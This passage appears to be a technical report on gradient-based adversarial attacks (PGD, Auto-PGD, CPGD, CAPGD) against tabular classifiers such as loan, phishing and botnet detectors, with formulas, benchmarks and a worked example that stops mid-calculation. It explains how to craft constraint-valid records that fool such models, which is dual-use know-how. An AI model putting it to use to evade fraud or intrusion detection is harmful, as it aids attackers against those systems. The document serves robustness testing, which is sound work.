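# Auto-PGD step sizes, momentum and restarts in constrained attacks on tabular models

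## Gradient attacks on tabular classifiers and the constraints they must respect

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a 2020 method for attacking image classifiers. Like other gradient attacks, it changes an input in small steps in the direction that raises the model's error. Its novelty was to adjust the step size according to the attack's progress. Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which a group around the University of Luxembourg developed in 2023 and 2024, adapts APGD to tabular data, which consists of records with named columns, such as loan applications, web addresses reduced to a set of counts, and summaries of network traffic. These columns depend on one another in ways that pixels do not, and an attack that ignores the dependence produces records that could not exist.

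Take a bank whose classifier marks a loan application for rejection. The applicant (invented here) asks for 10,000 euros over 36 months at 1% a month, and has 8 open credit accounts out of 10 in total. An attacker wants to alter the record slightly so that the model accepts it. Asking for 9,000 might do it, but the record also has a column for the monthly instalment. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the rule that ties the instalment $I$ to the amount $L$, the rate $R$ and the term $T$ in months:

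$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}$$

If a loan amount is reduced from 10,000 to 9,000 euros, the instalment must fall from 332.14 to 298.93. A record with the new amount and the old instalment is inconsistent, and a routine data check would reject it before it reached the model. Phishing records have similar constraints. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it.

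Write $x_{orig}$ for the original record as a list of numbers, $y$ for its correct label, $h_c$ for the model's score for class $c$, and $\Omega$ for the set of rules. The attacker needs a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_c h_c(x_{orig}+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad x_{orig}+\delta\models\Omega$$

The first condition requires the model to misclassify the altered record. The second requires the altered record to stay within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ of the original. The third requires it to satisfy the validity constraints, where $\models$ means "satisfies".

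A small enough perturbation limit keeps an altered image looking the same to a person, but it is less effective at preserving the meaning of a tabular record. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, points out that switching an applicant from employed to unemployed changes only one feature, yet a lender would be right to treat the two applicants differently. For tabular data, the limit is therefore mainly a convention for comparing attacks.

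Developers run these attacks on their own models to find out how easily someone could fool them, and the third condition matters a good deal in such tests. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, explains that if the tester throws out invalid records, as a real system would, and the attack doesn't account for the validity rules, every attempt fails and the model looks robust even though nobody has really tested it.

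### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack from which APGD, CPGD and CAPGD all descend. It assumes full access to the model, weights included. The attacker picks a loss $l(h(x),y)$ that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability; cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that probability, is the usual choice. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature rises. PGD takes a step along the gradient, pulls the result back inside the perturbation limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

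$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla l(h(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\right),\qquad x^{(0)}=x_{orig}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P_S$ is projection onto $S$, the set of points within $\epsilon$ of $x_{orig}$. The symbol sgn usually means the sign of each entry, but *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) explains that with the L2 norm (straight-line distance) it stands for the gradient divided by its length. Every step then has length $\eta$ before projection, however steep the loss is at that point.

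If a move is longer than $\epsilon$, projection under the L2 norm shortens it to length $\epsilon$ and keeps its direction. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the attack has moved two features by 0.6 and 0.8, an L2 distance of 1.0. Projection halves the move to 0.3 and 0.4.

The attacker still has to choose the step size and the number of steps. Large steps keep overshooting good points and hitting the limit, while with small steps the iterations may run out before the attack has moved far from its starting point.

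### From rules to penalties

The Luxembourg group distinguishes four kinds of constraint, and three of them are easy to enforce because they concern one feature at a time. Immutable features are those the attacker cannot change, such as the 19 columns of the loan data that the lender controls. The attack sets their gradient to zero. Bounds give each feature a minimum and a maximum, and the projection step clips values to that range. Types say whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. The 2023 version of the attacks rounds whole-number features towards their original values so that rounding can never push them over a bound. For example, if the attack has raised a count from 3 to 4.7, the count becomes 4 rather than 5.

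Relations between features are the difficult type of constraint. A relation may combine features, constants and the record's original values by arithmetic, compare the results, and join several comparisons with "and" or "or". The original values are needed because some constraints limit how a record may change. In the network-traffic data, for example, the attacker may add connections but not remove any.

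A gradient attack cannot use a rule that is simply true or false, since such a rule gives no hint of which way to move. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turned each relation into a penalty in their 2021 paper, a number that is zero when the relation holds and grows with the size of the violation. The translation is mechanical:

| Relation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
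| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ tiny |
| both of two relations | sum of their penalties |
| either of two relations | smaller of their penalties |

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the 2024 conference paper on CAPGD, work through a rule from the loan data. The term must be 36 or 60 months, and open accounts must not exceed total accounts. Its penalty is

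$$\min(|term-36|,\,|term-60|)+\max(0,\,open-total)$$

The applicant above, with a term of 36 months and 8 open accounts out of 10, has a penalty of zero. An altered record with a term of 40 months and 12 open accounts out of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, which the attack can lower by moving the term towards 36 or bringing the two account counts closer together. Conditional rules can be handled the same way. In the phishing data, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash, which means that either the count of "http" is zero or the count of slashes is above zero. The "either" row of the table gives the penalty for this rule.

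Subtracting all the penalties from the model's loss gives the penalised loss, the quantity that both CPGD and CAPGD try to raise:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=l(h(x),y)-\sum_{\omega_i\in\Omega}penalty(x,\omega_i)$$

The formula weights every relation equally and has no coefficient to balance the model's loss against the constraint penalties. With many relations, the penalties can outweigh the loss. A high penalised loss also does not prove that a record is valid. For example, a record with a model loss of 5 and a penalty of 0.1 scores 4.9, higher than a valid record with a loss of 3, but it breaks a rule and so does not count as a successful attack. Validity therefore needs a separate check at the end.

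### CPGD and the repair operator

Constrained PGD (CPGD), from the 2021 paper, is PGD with the penalised loss in place of the ordinary one, plus a repair operator $R$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(R\!\left(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})\big)\right)\right)$$

The step size $\eta^{(k)}$ shrinks on a schedule fixed in advance, whatever happens to the loss.

In this first form, the gradient covered only convex penalties, where going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The penalty on the loan term is not convex. It has low points at 36 and 60 months and a peak at 48, so the term the attack ends up with depends on which side of 48 months it starts. Repair was meant to handle the constraints the gradient left out directly.

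The later papers use "repair" in a narrower sense, which this report follows from here on. Where a constraint has the form "feature = expression", the repair operator sets the feature to the value of the expression. For example, once the attack has cut the loan to 9,000 euros, repair sets the instalment to 298.93. Repair does not guarantee that inequalities or other relations hold. Equality constraints need this step because a penalty like $|a-b|$ is equally steep however close $a$ and $b$ are, so a step of fixed length will usually overshoot the exact solution. The 2024 paper also applies repair after projection, the reverse of the order above.

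In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran CPGD against a neural network on 4,000 loan applications from the rejected class. It produced records that were valid and also fooled the model for only 9.85% of the applications, while plain PGD produced none. CPGD satisfied the constraints for 61.68% of the applications and fooled the model for 22.03%. If these outcomes had been independent, both would have occurred for about 13.6% of applications. The lower observed rate suggests that the two goals conflicted. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%.

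On botnet traffic, the same attack failed completely. Plain PGD fooled the model on all 389 records, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. CPGD fooled it on only 17.57%, and again none were valid. The paper attributes this to the dataset's 360 relations, which add 360 terms to the loss, with gradients that point in different and sometimes opposite directions. This explanation is plausible and fits the drop from 100% to 17.57%, which suggests the penalties were strong enough to interfere with fooling the model but did not produce valid records.

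The 2021 paper's second attack, MOEVA, did far better. It is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It evolves a population of altered records, selecting for misclassification, closeness to the original and low penalties. MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the loan applications and all of the botnet records, but it is slow. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) of 2024 runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

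A gradient attack is therefore worth improving mainly because it takes little compute. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD performed poorly partly because it used a fixed step-size schedule, did not account for whether the loss was rising, and always started from the original record. APGD already addressed the first two problems.

### The common test bed

Most measurements of CAPGD come from one set of experiments on four datasets in the 2024 paper. The last column counts only relations between features.

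| Dataset | What a record describes | Critical class | Records | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | a web address | phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | a loan application | rejected | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| CTU | network traffic | botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | an intensive-care patient | did not survive | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

The counts vary a little between papers. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark built on the same data, lists 9 relations for LCLD and 31 for WiDS. LCLD's 28 features also become 47 columns when each category gets its own column.

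URL is the simplest of the four. LCLD has few relations, but most of them are non-linear, including the instalment formula. CTU is difficult because it has 360 relations. Of these, 324 order traffic statistics (for example, a minimum may not exceed a maximum), 34 cap the bytes per packet at 1,500, and the other two are equations that each involve 90 features.

For each dataset, the group trained five neural networks of different designs. TabTransformer uses self-attention to represent each categorical feature in relation to the others. TabNet passes each record through a series of sub-networks, each of which selects the features it uses. RLN (regularization learning network) learns how strongly to limit the size of the network's weights, which leaves most of them close to zero. STG (stochastic gates) learns which features to keep by randomly switching them on and off during training. VIME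 first learns the structure of the data without labels, then learns to predict. On these tasks, the five perform about as well as XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, so the attacks are tested on competitive models.

All attacks use L2 distance with $\epsilon=0.5$. If every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 paper, an attack can change one feature by half its range or 25 features by a tenth of their ranges. It cannot switch a loan term from 36 to 60 months, because the two permitted values would be a distance of 1 apart. CPGD and CAPGD get only ten iterations each, compared with the 1,000 that CPGD had in 2021. Each experiment runs with five random seeds, and the attacks target only records of the critical class that the model initially classifies correctly.

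### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the share of records that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, measures the attack's success. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. If the attack's output breaks a constraint, the attack counts as failed and the original record counts as correctly classified.

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 phishing addresses and the model classifies 940 of them correctly. The attacker alters only those 940. The model now classifies 800 of the altered records as legitimate, but 100 of those break a constraint, for instance by having a hostname longer than the address, so only 700 attacks succeed. The model is still counted as correct on 240 of the 1,000 records, a robust accuracy of 24%. Without the constraint check, robust accuracy would be 14%.

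The 60 records that the model misclassified before the attack stay in the denominator, as they do in the published tables. Each table lists a "clean" accuracy, here 94%, which is the highest that robust accuracy can be and the value it takes when the attack never succeeds. For the same reason, robust accuracy and success rate need not add up to 100%. The attack in the example succeeded on 700 of 940 records, or 74.5%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 25.5%, but the tables would list a robust accuracy of 24%. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two figures add up to 100% only when the count includes only records that the model classified correctly at the start.

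## How Auto-PGD chooses its step size, uses momentum and restarts

Croce and Hein (2020) developed Auto-PGD (APGD) to check defences, after stronger or better-tuned attacks had repeatedly broken image classifiers described as robust. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traces part of the problem to PGD, the standard test, which requires the user to pick a step size. The best value differs from model to model, and a poor choice makes a weak model look robust. With APGD, the user chooses only the number of iterations.

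### Three faults in ordinary PGD

Their first criticism of PGD is its fixed step size. Near a peak of the loss, steps of constant length can jump back and forth across it without converging, even on convex problems, the easiest kind. The gradient shrinks near a smooth peak, but PGD's steps stay the same length. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also concludes that PGD can fail to converge on convex problems because of how it sets step lengths.

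The size of the fixed step also strongly affects the result. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested this with ten-step PGD on normalised tabular data. With steps of 0.01, a conventional choice, PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the size of the perturbation limit. PGD grew stronger as the step grew, and it overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 and above. Much of the difference arises because ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so under a larger limit PGD cannot get as far as FGSM does in one step.

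PGD also uses the same step size whether the user allows 100 iterations or 1,000. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step was extremely small, and such small steps gave no better final result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. CPGD had also gained little from extra iterations in 2021.

The remaining fault is that PGD's step size stays the same whether the loss is rising, falling or flat. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can trap the attack in a loop. Suppose the nearest peak of the loss lies just outside the perturbation limit. A step along the boundary overshoots it, the next step comes back, and projection puts the attack on exactly the point it occupied two iterations earlier. Since PGD's next move depends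 only on its current position, it repeats the same two moves forever, and every further iteration is wasted. Longer loops also occur. Doldo and colleagues looked at images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that PGD had failed to get misclassified. Half of these runs had entered a loop within 33 iterations on one model, 40 on another and 442 on a third.

### The update rule and its momentum

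APGD runs as follows:

1. Take one ordinary PGD step of size 2ε from the starting point. Store whichever of the two points has the higher loss as the best point so far.
2. At every later iteration, compute a PGD step and blend it with the previous move.
3. If the new point has a higher loss than the stored one, store it instead.
4. At a checkpoint, test two conditions. If either holds, halve the step size and go back to the stored point.
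5. At the end, return the stored point, which need not be the last one visited.

The blend in item 2 is where momentum comes in. Write $f$ for the loss and keep the other symbols from PGD. APGD first computes a candidate $z$ exactly as PGD would, then combines it with the last displacement:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big)\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\big(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\big(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\big)\right)$$

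Croce and Hein set α to 0.75, so each move is three quarters new step and one quarter previous move. The second projection is needed because adding the previous move can put the attack outside the limit even when the candidate is within it.

If a single feature starts at 0, with ε = 0.5 and a first step of 1.0, a positive gradient moves it to 1.0 and projection brings it back to 0.5. If the next gradient is negative, PGD moves the feature to −0.5, the opposite edge. APGD takes three quarters of that move (−0.75) and adds a quarter of the previous move (0.125), so the feature ends at −0.125.

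Croce and Hein use momentum because the early steps are long and they want previous steps to keep some influence. In the update formula, APGD's momentum mainly shortens the move after the gradient reverses. While the gradient keeps its direction and projection does not interfere, momentum changes nothing, because three quarters of a step plus a quarter of an equal step make one step. When the gradient reverses, the next move is only half as long (0.75 minus 0.25).

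An earlier attack used a different kind of momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept a running total of gradients, $g$, and stepped in the direction of the total:

$$g^{(k+1)}=\mu\,g^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla f(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla f(x^{(k)})\|_1},\qquad x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}+\frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(g^{(k+1)}\big)$$

Here μ is a decay factor that sets how long old gradients count, and $T$ is the number of iterations. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. The step size is fixed at ε/T, so $T$ steps cannot exceed ε and the attack needs no projection back to the limit.

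Dong and colleagues' total adds up the directions in which the loss rose, regardless of how far the attack then moved, whereas APGD's momentum uses the attack's actual move after projection. In APGD, if the limit cut a move short, only the shortened move carries over, and if the attack was stuck at the boundary and did not move, nothing carries over.

Dong and colleagues also had a different purpose. They mainly wanted altered images that would also fool models the attacker could not inspect. Momentum raised the rate at which images built against one network, Inception v3, fooled another, Inception v4, from 22.8% to 48.8%. Against Inception v3 itself, the success rate was 100% with or without momentum, so the result doesn't show whether momentum helps an attacker with full access to the model, which is the situation APGD assumes.

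### When the step size halves

The first step is 2ε, the full width of the region that the perturbation limit allows. APGD keeps this step size for the first 22% of its iterations to explore, then moves towards shorter steps that search more closely around good points. Croce and Hein allow such a long first phase because experience with PGD had shown that several runs from random starting points often succeed where a single run fails. This suggests that an attack should look across the whole region before it commits to one part.

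Checkpoints come at fixed fractions $p_j$ of the iteration budget $N$:

$$w_j=\lceil p_j N\rceil,\qquad p_0=0,\quad p_1=0.22,\quad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max\{p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06\}$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Each window is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, until windows reach a minimum of 6%. This gives the fractions 0, 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99. For a run of 100 iterations, the windows look like this:

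| Window | Length | Rises in loss needed to pass Condition 1 | Step size if every earlier checkpoint halved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | 22 | 17 | 2ε |
| 22 to 41 | 19 | 15 | ε |
| 41 to 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/2 |
| 57 to 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/4 |
| 70 to 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/8 |
| 80 to 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/16 |
| 87 to 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/32 |
| 93 to 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |

A halving at iteration 99 has no effect, because no update follows it. The smallest step such a run can use is therefore ε/64, or 1/128 of the first step.

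The checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, so the windows between them lengthen as the budget grows. A run of 1,000 iterations explores for 220 before the first check, whereas CAPGD runs for only ten iterations and has very short windows. The windows shrink over the course of a run because small steps tend to bring small but frequent gains, so fewer iterations are enough to judge a step size.

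The schedule only says when APGD considers a halving. Whether it halves depends on two conditions, and either is enough. Condition 1 counts how often the loss rose from one iteration to the next during the window:

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i+1)})>f(x^{(i)})\big]<\rho\,(w_j-w_{j-1}),\qquad \rho=0.75$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If fewer than three quarters of the moves raised the loss, the step is probably too long, and APGD halves it. Otherwise, APGD keeps the current step size.

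Condition 2 looks at the highest loss found so far, $f_{\max}$:

$$\eta^{(w_{j-1})}=\eta^{(w_j)}\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\max}^{(w_{j-1})}=f_{\max}^{(w_j)}$$

Condition 2 holds when the previous checkpoint did not halve the step and the best loss has not improved since then. It is meant to break loops that Condition 1 would miss. A loop between two points raises the loss on only half of its moves, so Condition 1 catches it. But a loop of four points with losses of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, which then drops back to 2.0, raises the loss on three moves in four. In the window from iterations 41 to 57, that makes 12 rises out of 16, exactly enough for Condition 1 to keep the step, although the attack is making no progress. Condition 2 catches this loop because the best loss has stayed at 2.3. Doldo and colleagues often saw ordinary PGD fall into loops of four or more points on small images.

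The requirement about the previous checkpoint gives a new step size two windows to find a better loss before the lack of one can, by itself, cause another halving. Condition 1 can still cause a halving at any checkpoint.

### Returning to the best point

Whenever APGD halves its step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss found so far, which is called the best-point restart. For example, if the loss reached 2.3 at iteration 15 but has dropped to 1.9 when the attack halves its step size at iteration 22, the attack resumes from the point it had reached at iteration 15. Croce and Hein use this rule because a shorter step makes the search more local, and a local search should take place around the best candidate. Without the restart, the attack could take its shorter steps in a poor part of the region because it was there when the step size was halved.

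A random restart begins a new run from a new starting point. The step size returns to 2ε and nothing carries over from the earlier run, whereas a best-point restart happens within a run and keeps the shorter step.

In the published algorithm, restarting from the best point has a small side effect. The momentum term uses the difference between the last two points, which after a restart is the jump back to the best point. The next update adds a quarter of that jump, which pushes the attack slightly past the best point.

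### Results on image classifiers

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on four robust models, two for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave PGD the same momentum as APGD to isolate the effect of the step size. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and ran APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached the highest loss at every budget and almost always the lowest robust accuracy, while PGD's loss levelled off below APGD's at every step size. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first and ended higher, as expected from a longer exploration phase.

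In a repeat of the comparison, PGD without momentum behaved much like PGD with momentum, levelling off early while APGD continued to improve. On MNIST, however, it reached clearly lower losses than the momentum version, and its robust accuracy was also worse.

A larger experiment covered 43 models that their developers had trained to resist changes in the L∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any single pixel. PGD ran in six versions: three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. All the attacks had 100 iterations and five random restarts. Croce and Hein used three losses:

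- Cross-entropy.
- The CW loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.
- The DLR loss, their own invention, which divides that difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that a model cannot weaken the attack merely by rescaling its scores.

| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six versions of PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 |
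|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The last column shows the version of PGD that was most often the best of the six. APGD's lead over it is only one to two percentage points on average. The counts in the second column are more impressive because they compare one run of APGD with the best of six attacks. The best version varied from model to model, so a tester would have to run all six to find it.

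CAPGD's experiments use the L2 norm, for which there is less evidence from image models. Croce and Hein tested only six models trained for L2 robustness. Their totals over all 49 models imply that, for the three losses, APGD was best on four, five and four of these six, respectively.

The robust accuracies with the cross-entropy loss for three of the individual models also show what momentum contributes. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images, and adversarial interpolation is a 2020 variant of it.

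| Model | PGD, ε/4 | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.83 | 44.81 | 46.46 | 44.99 | 44.56 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.88 | 90.29 | 91.97 | 91.03 | 89.40 |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.42 | 71.48 | 62.52 | 68.88 | 69.36 |

On the CIFAR-10 model with ordinary adversarial training, momentum makes almost no difference at a step of ε/4 but lowers robust accuracy by 1.47 points at 2ε. This fits Croce and Hein's reason for including momentum, which is to restrain long steps. APGD lowers robust accuracy further than the best version of PGD, by 0.25 points on this model and 0.89 points on the MNIST model. Step halving and best-point restarts together produce this improvement, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

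The third row is an exception, where PGD with a constant step of 2ε and no momentum beats APGD by almost seven points and is the best attack. Most of the models on which APGD lost were of this kind. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so that its gradient no longer leads towards misclassification. Following the gradient carefully would then be of little use, and PGD with huge steps would work better because it is a partly informed random search. Momentum and step halving both make the search less random, which would explain why they hurt. Even the constant-step attack greatly overstated this model's robustness, since an ensemble of attacks brought its accuracy down to 36.45%. A tabular loss with hundreds of conflicting penalties might mislead an attack in a similar way, but the image experiments do not test this.

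### Later tests of APGD

Croce and Hein built that ensemble, AutoAttack, by combining APGD, run with two different losses, with two other attacks. It became a standard test and is still in use. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses AutoAttack's version for randomised classifiers as its main measure of robustness.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest independent comparison. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image models, with at most 2,000 queries to the model per image. Its score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, with 100% as the maximum. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97.5%, while the best fixed-step attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), scored 94.6%. Under the L2 norm, APGD tied for first with 92.9%. On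 ImageNet, which has larger photographs, BIM scored 98% under L∞ and APGD scored 97%.

None of the attacks that came first in these rankings used a fixed step, and only some of the best ones used momentum. This supports adjusting the step more than it supports using momentum, but the evidence is indirect because the attacks differ in many other ways.

Cinà and colleagues also found that implementation details can matter more than any of APGD's rules. One software library's version of APGD used five random starting points by default, while the original used one. The extra runs used up the query budget, and the score on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm fell from 90.9% to 26%. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, an implementation that used the DLR loss by default scored 97%, while one that used cross-entropy scored 39.1%.

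The one recent study that reports poor results for APGD, by Doldo and colleagues, compared it with PGD at a fixed step of ε/4 on seven CIFAR models. PGD reduced robust accuracy further on five of them. Doldo and colleagues also argue that Croce and Hein's original comparison was unfair to PGD, because a run stuck in a loop should jump to a new random starting point instead of using up its iterations. The objection is reasonable, but in their own tests such jumps improved PGD by at most 0.34 percentage points.

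PGD led by 7 to 12 points on four of the five models where it won, far more than in any ordinary case in the 2020 results. One of these four models appears in both studies. Doldo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 69.35% for APGD on it, while Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% with the same loss and perturbation limit. For PGD with a step of ε/4, the two studies' results are close, at 62.02% and 61.86%. The most likely explanation is a problem with how APGD ran in the newer study, at least on that model. On the three models without a large gap, the attacks are within 1.3 points of each other, and APGD is ahead on two. A fixed step of ε/4 is thus nearly as good as APGD on many image models, but a tester with a new kind of model or data does not know in advance which fixed step will work well.

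## How CAPGD combines momentum with projection and repair

CAPGD uses nearly the same update as APGD. It replaces the model's loss with the penalised loss, so the gradient also reflects broken rules, and it repairs each new point after projecting it. Image attacks have no repair step, so experiments on APGD do not show how repair works alongside momentum and the perturbation limit.

### The update line by line

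Simonetto and colleagues give pseudocode for CAPGD in their 2024 paper. The table lists its operations in order and compares each with APGD.

| Operation | Compared with APGD |
|---|---|
| Compute the gradient of the penalised loss | Changed: APGD uses the model's loss alone |
| Take the first step and project it, without repair | Kept |
| Store the better of the starting point and the first point | Kept, but judged by the penalised loss |
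| At each later iteration, take a step and project it to get a candidate | Kept |
| Blend the candidate with the previous move, with α = 0.75 | Kept |
| Project the blend back inside the perturbation limit | Kept |
| Repair the features that equations define | New |
| Store the repaired point if its penalised loss is the highest so far | Changed: the point has moved since its last projection |
| At a checkpoint, halve the step size if either of APGD's conditions holds | Kept, but without the best-point restart |
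| Return the stored point | Kept |

With $R$ for the repair operator and $z^{(k+1)}$ for the candidate, the update after the first iteration is

$$x^{(k+1)} = R\!\left(P_S\!\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\big(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\big(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\big)\right)\right)$$

In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues printed the last difference as $x^{(k)}-x^{(k+1)}$, and Simonetto repeated this in the 2024 thesis. It must be a misprint, because the attack would need the new point to compute the new point. Solving the misprinted equation, with projection and repair left out, gives a step 60% of the way to the candidate, with no momentum. The 2024 pseudocode has the correct term.

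The 2023 preprint scales the gradient to length 1 under the L2 norm, while the 2024 formulas add the raw gradient multiplied by the step size. The raw gradient is probably shorthand, since Croce and Hein write their formulas the same way even though they explain that the step's direction depends on the norm. TabularBench's reference page for the released code lists no setting for scaling the gradient.

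Scaling the gradient matters more for CAPGD than for an image attack. When a model is very confident in the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes, but the gradient of the penalty for a broken equation does not. If the model's gradient has length 0.01 and the record breaks the rule s = a + b, whose penalty has a gradient of length 1.73, the penalty determines the direction almost entirely. If the record breaks no rule, the model's gradient alone sets the direction, and scaling turns it into a full-length step, whereas without scaling the attack would hardly move.

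### How the repair operator works

Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD could get stuck among invalid records because it did not check the constraints between iterations. CPGD already had a repair function, but someone had to write it for each dataset. CAPGD's version works from the list of constraints:

1. Go through the constraints one at a time.
2. Skip any constraint that is not an equation with a single feature on the left.
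3. If the equation does not hold, set that feature to the value of the right-hand side.

The restriction to a single feature keeps the repair unambiguous. For the rule s = a + b, the current values of a and b leave only one possible value for s. But if a record breaks the rule a ≤ b, an attack could lower a, raise b or do both. An equation such as a + b = c + d has the same problem, and an "either/or" rule also requires a choice between its branches. Any of these changes could break another constraint, and repairing that one could break the first again. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues cite this risk of cycles as their reason for repairing only relations like s = a + b.

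Repair can leave even equations unsatisfied, because the pseudocode goes through the constraints once, without sorting them. If t = s/2 comes before s = a + b in the list, repair computes t from the old value of s and then changes s.

Repair can also conflict with the bounds on a feature. In the loan data, the bounds are the smallest and largest values in the training set. If repair calculates an instalment above the upper bound, clipping it to that bound breaks the equation that repair was enforcing. Simonetto and colleagues say that repair preserves bounds, feature types and immutable features, although their pseudocode has no lines for this. They acknowledge that conflicts between bounds and relations can produce invalid records when the perturbation limit is large. In the thesis, Simonetto describes repair as projecting the record back into the valid space, which is too strong a claim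 for any dataset that also has inequalities.

It is also unclear when CAPGD rounds whole-number features. The 2023 preprint includes rounding in the repair step, so it happens at every iteration. The 2024 pseudocode has no rounding step, and TabularBench's list of settings has no switch for one. The timing could affect the result. Suppose three successive steps would each raise a count of 3 by 0.4. If the attack rounds only at the end, the count reaches 4.2 and becomes 4. If it rounds towards the original value after every step, the count goes back to 3 each time. Momentum does not help, because the previous move is zero after rounding.

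Moves this small are plausible. An attack that spread the L2 limit of 0.5 evenly over the 63 features of the URL data would change each by 6.3% of its range, which is less than the 10% needed to raise a count that runs from 0 to 10 by one.

### A worked example

Consider an invented record with three features, a, b and s, and the rule s = a + b. The original record is (1, 1, 2), the perturbation limit is 0.5, and the first step is therefore 1. Let the model's loss equal s, so that the penalised loss is

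$$\mathcal{L}(a,b,s)=s-|s-a-b|$$

The attack scales gradients to length 1. The penalty has a kink where the equation holds exactly, and the example treats its slope there as zero, as software usually does.

In the first iteration, the equation holds, so the gradient is (0, 0, 1). A step of 1 leads to (1, 1, 3), and projection shortens the move to 0.5, which gives (1, 1, 2.5). The pseudocode does not repair this first point. The point's penalised loss is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as the original record's, so the original remains stored.

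At the start of the second iteration, s exceeds a + b by 0.5. Raising s would add as much to the penalty as to the model's loss, while raising a or b would reduce the penalty. The scaled gradient is therefore (0.707, 0.707, 0), and the step leads to (1.707, 1.707, 2.5), which is 1.118 from the original. Projection gives the candidate (1.316, 1.316, 2.224).

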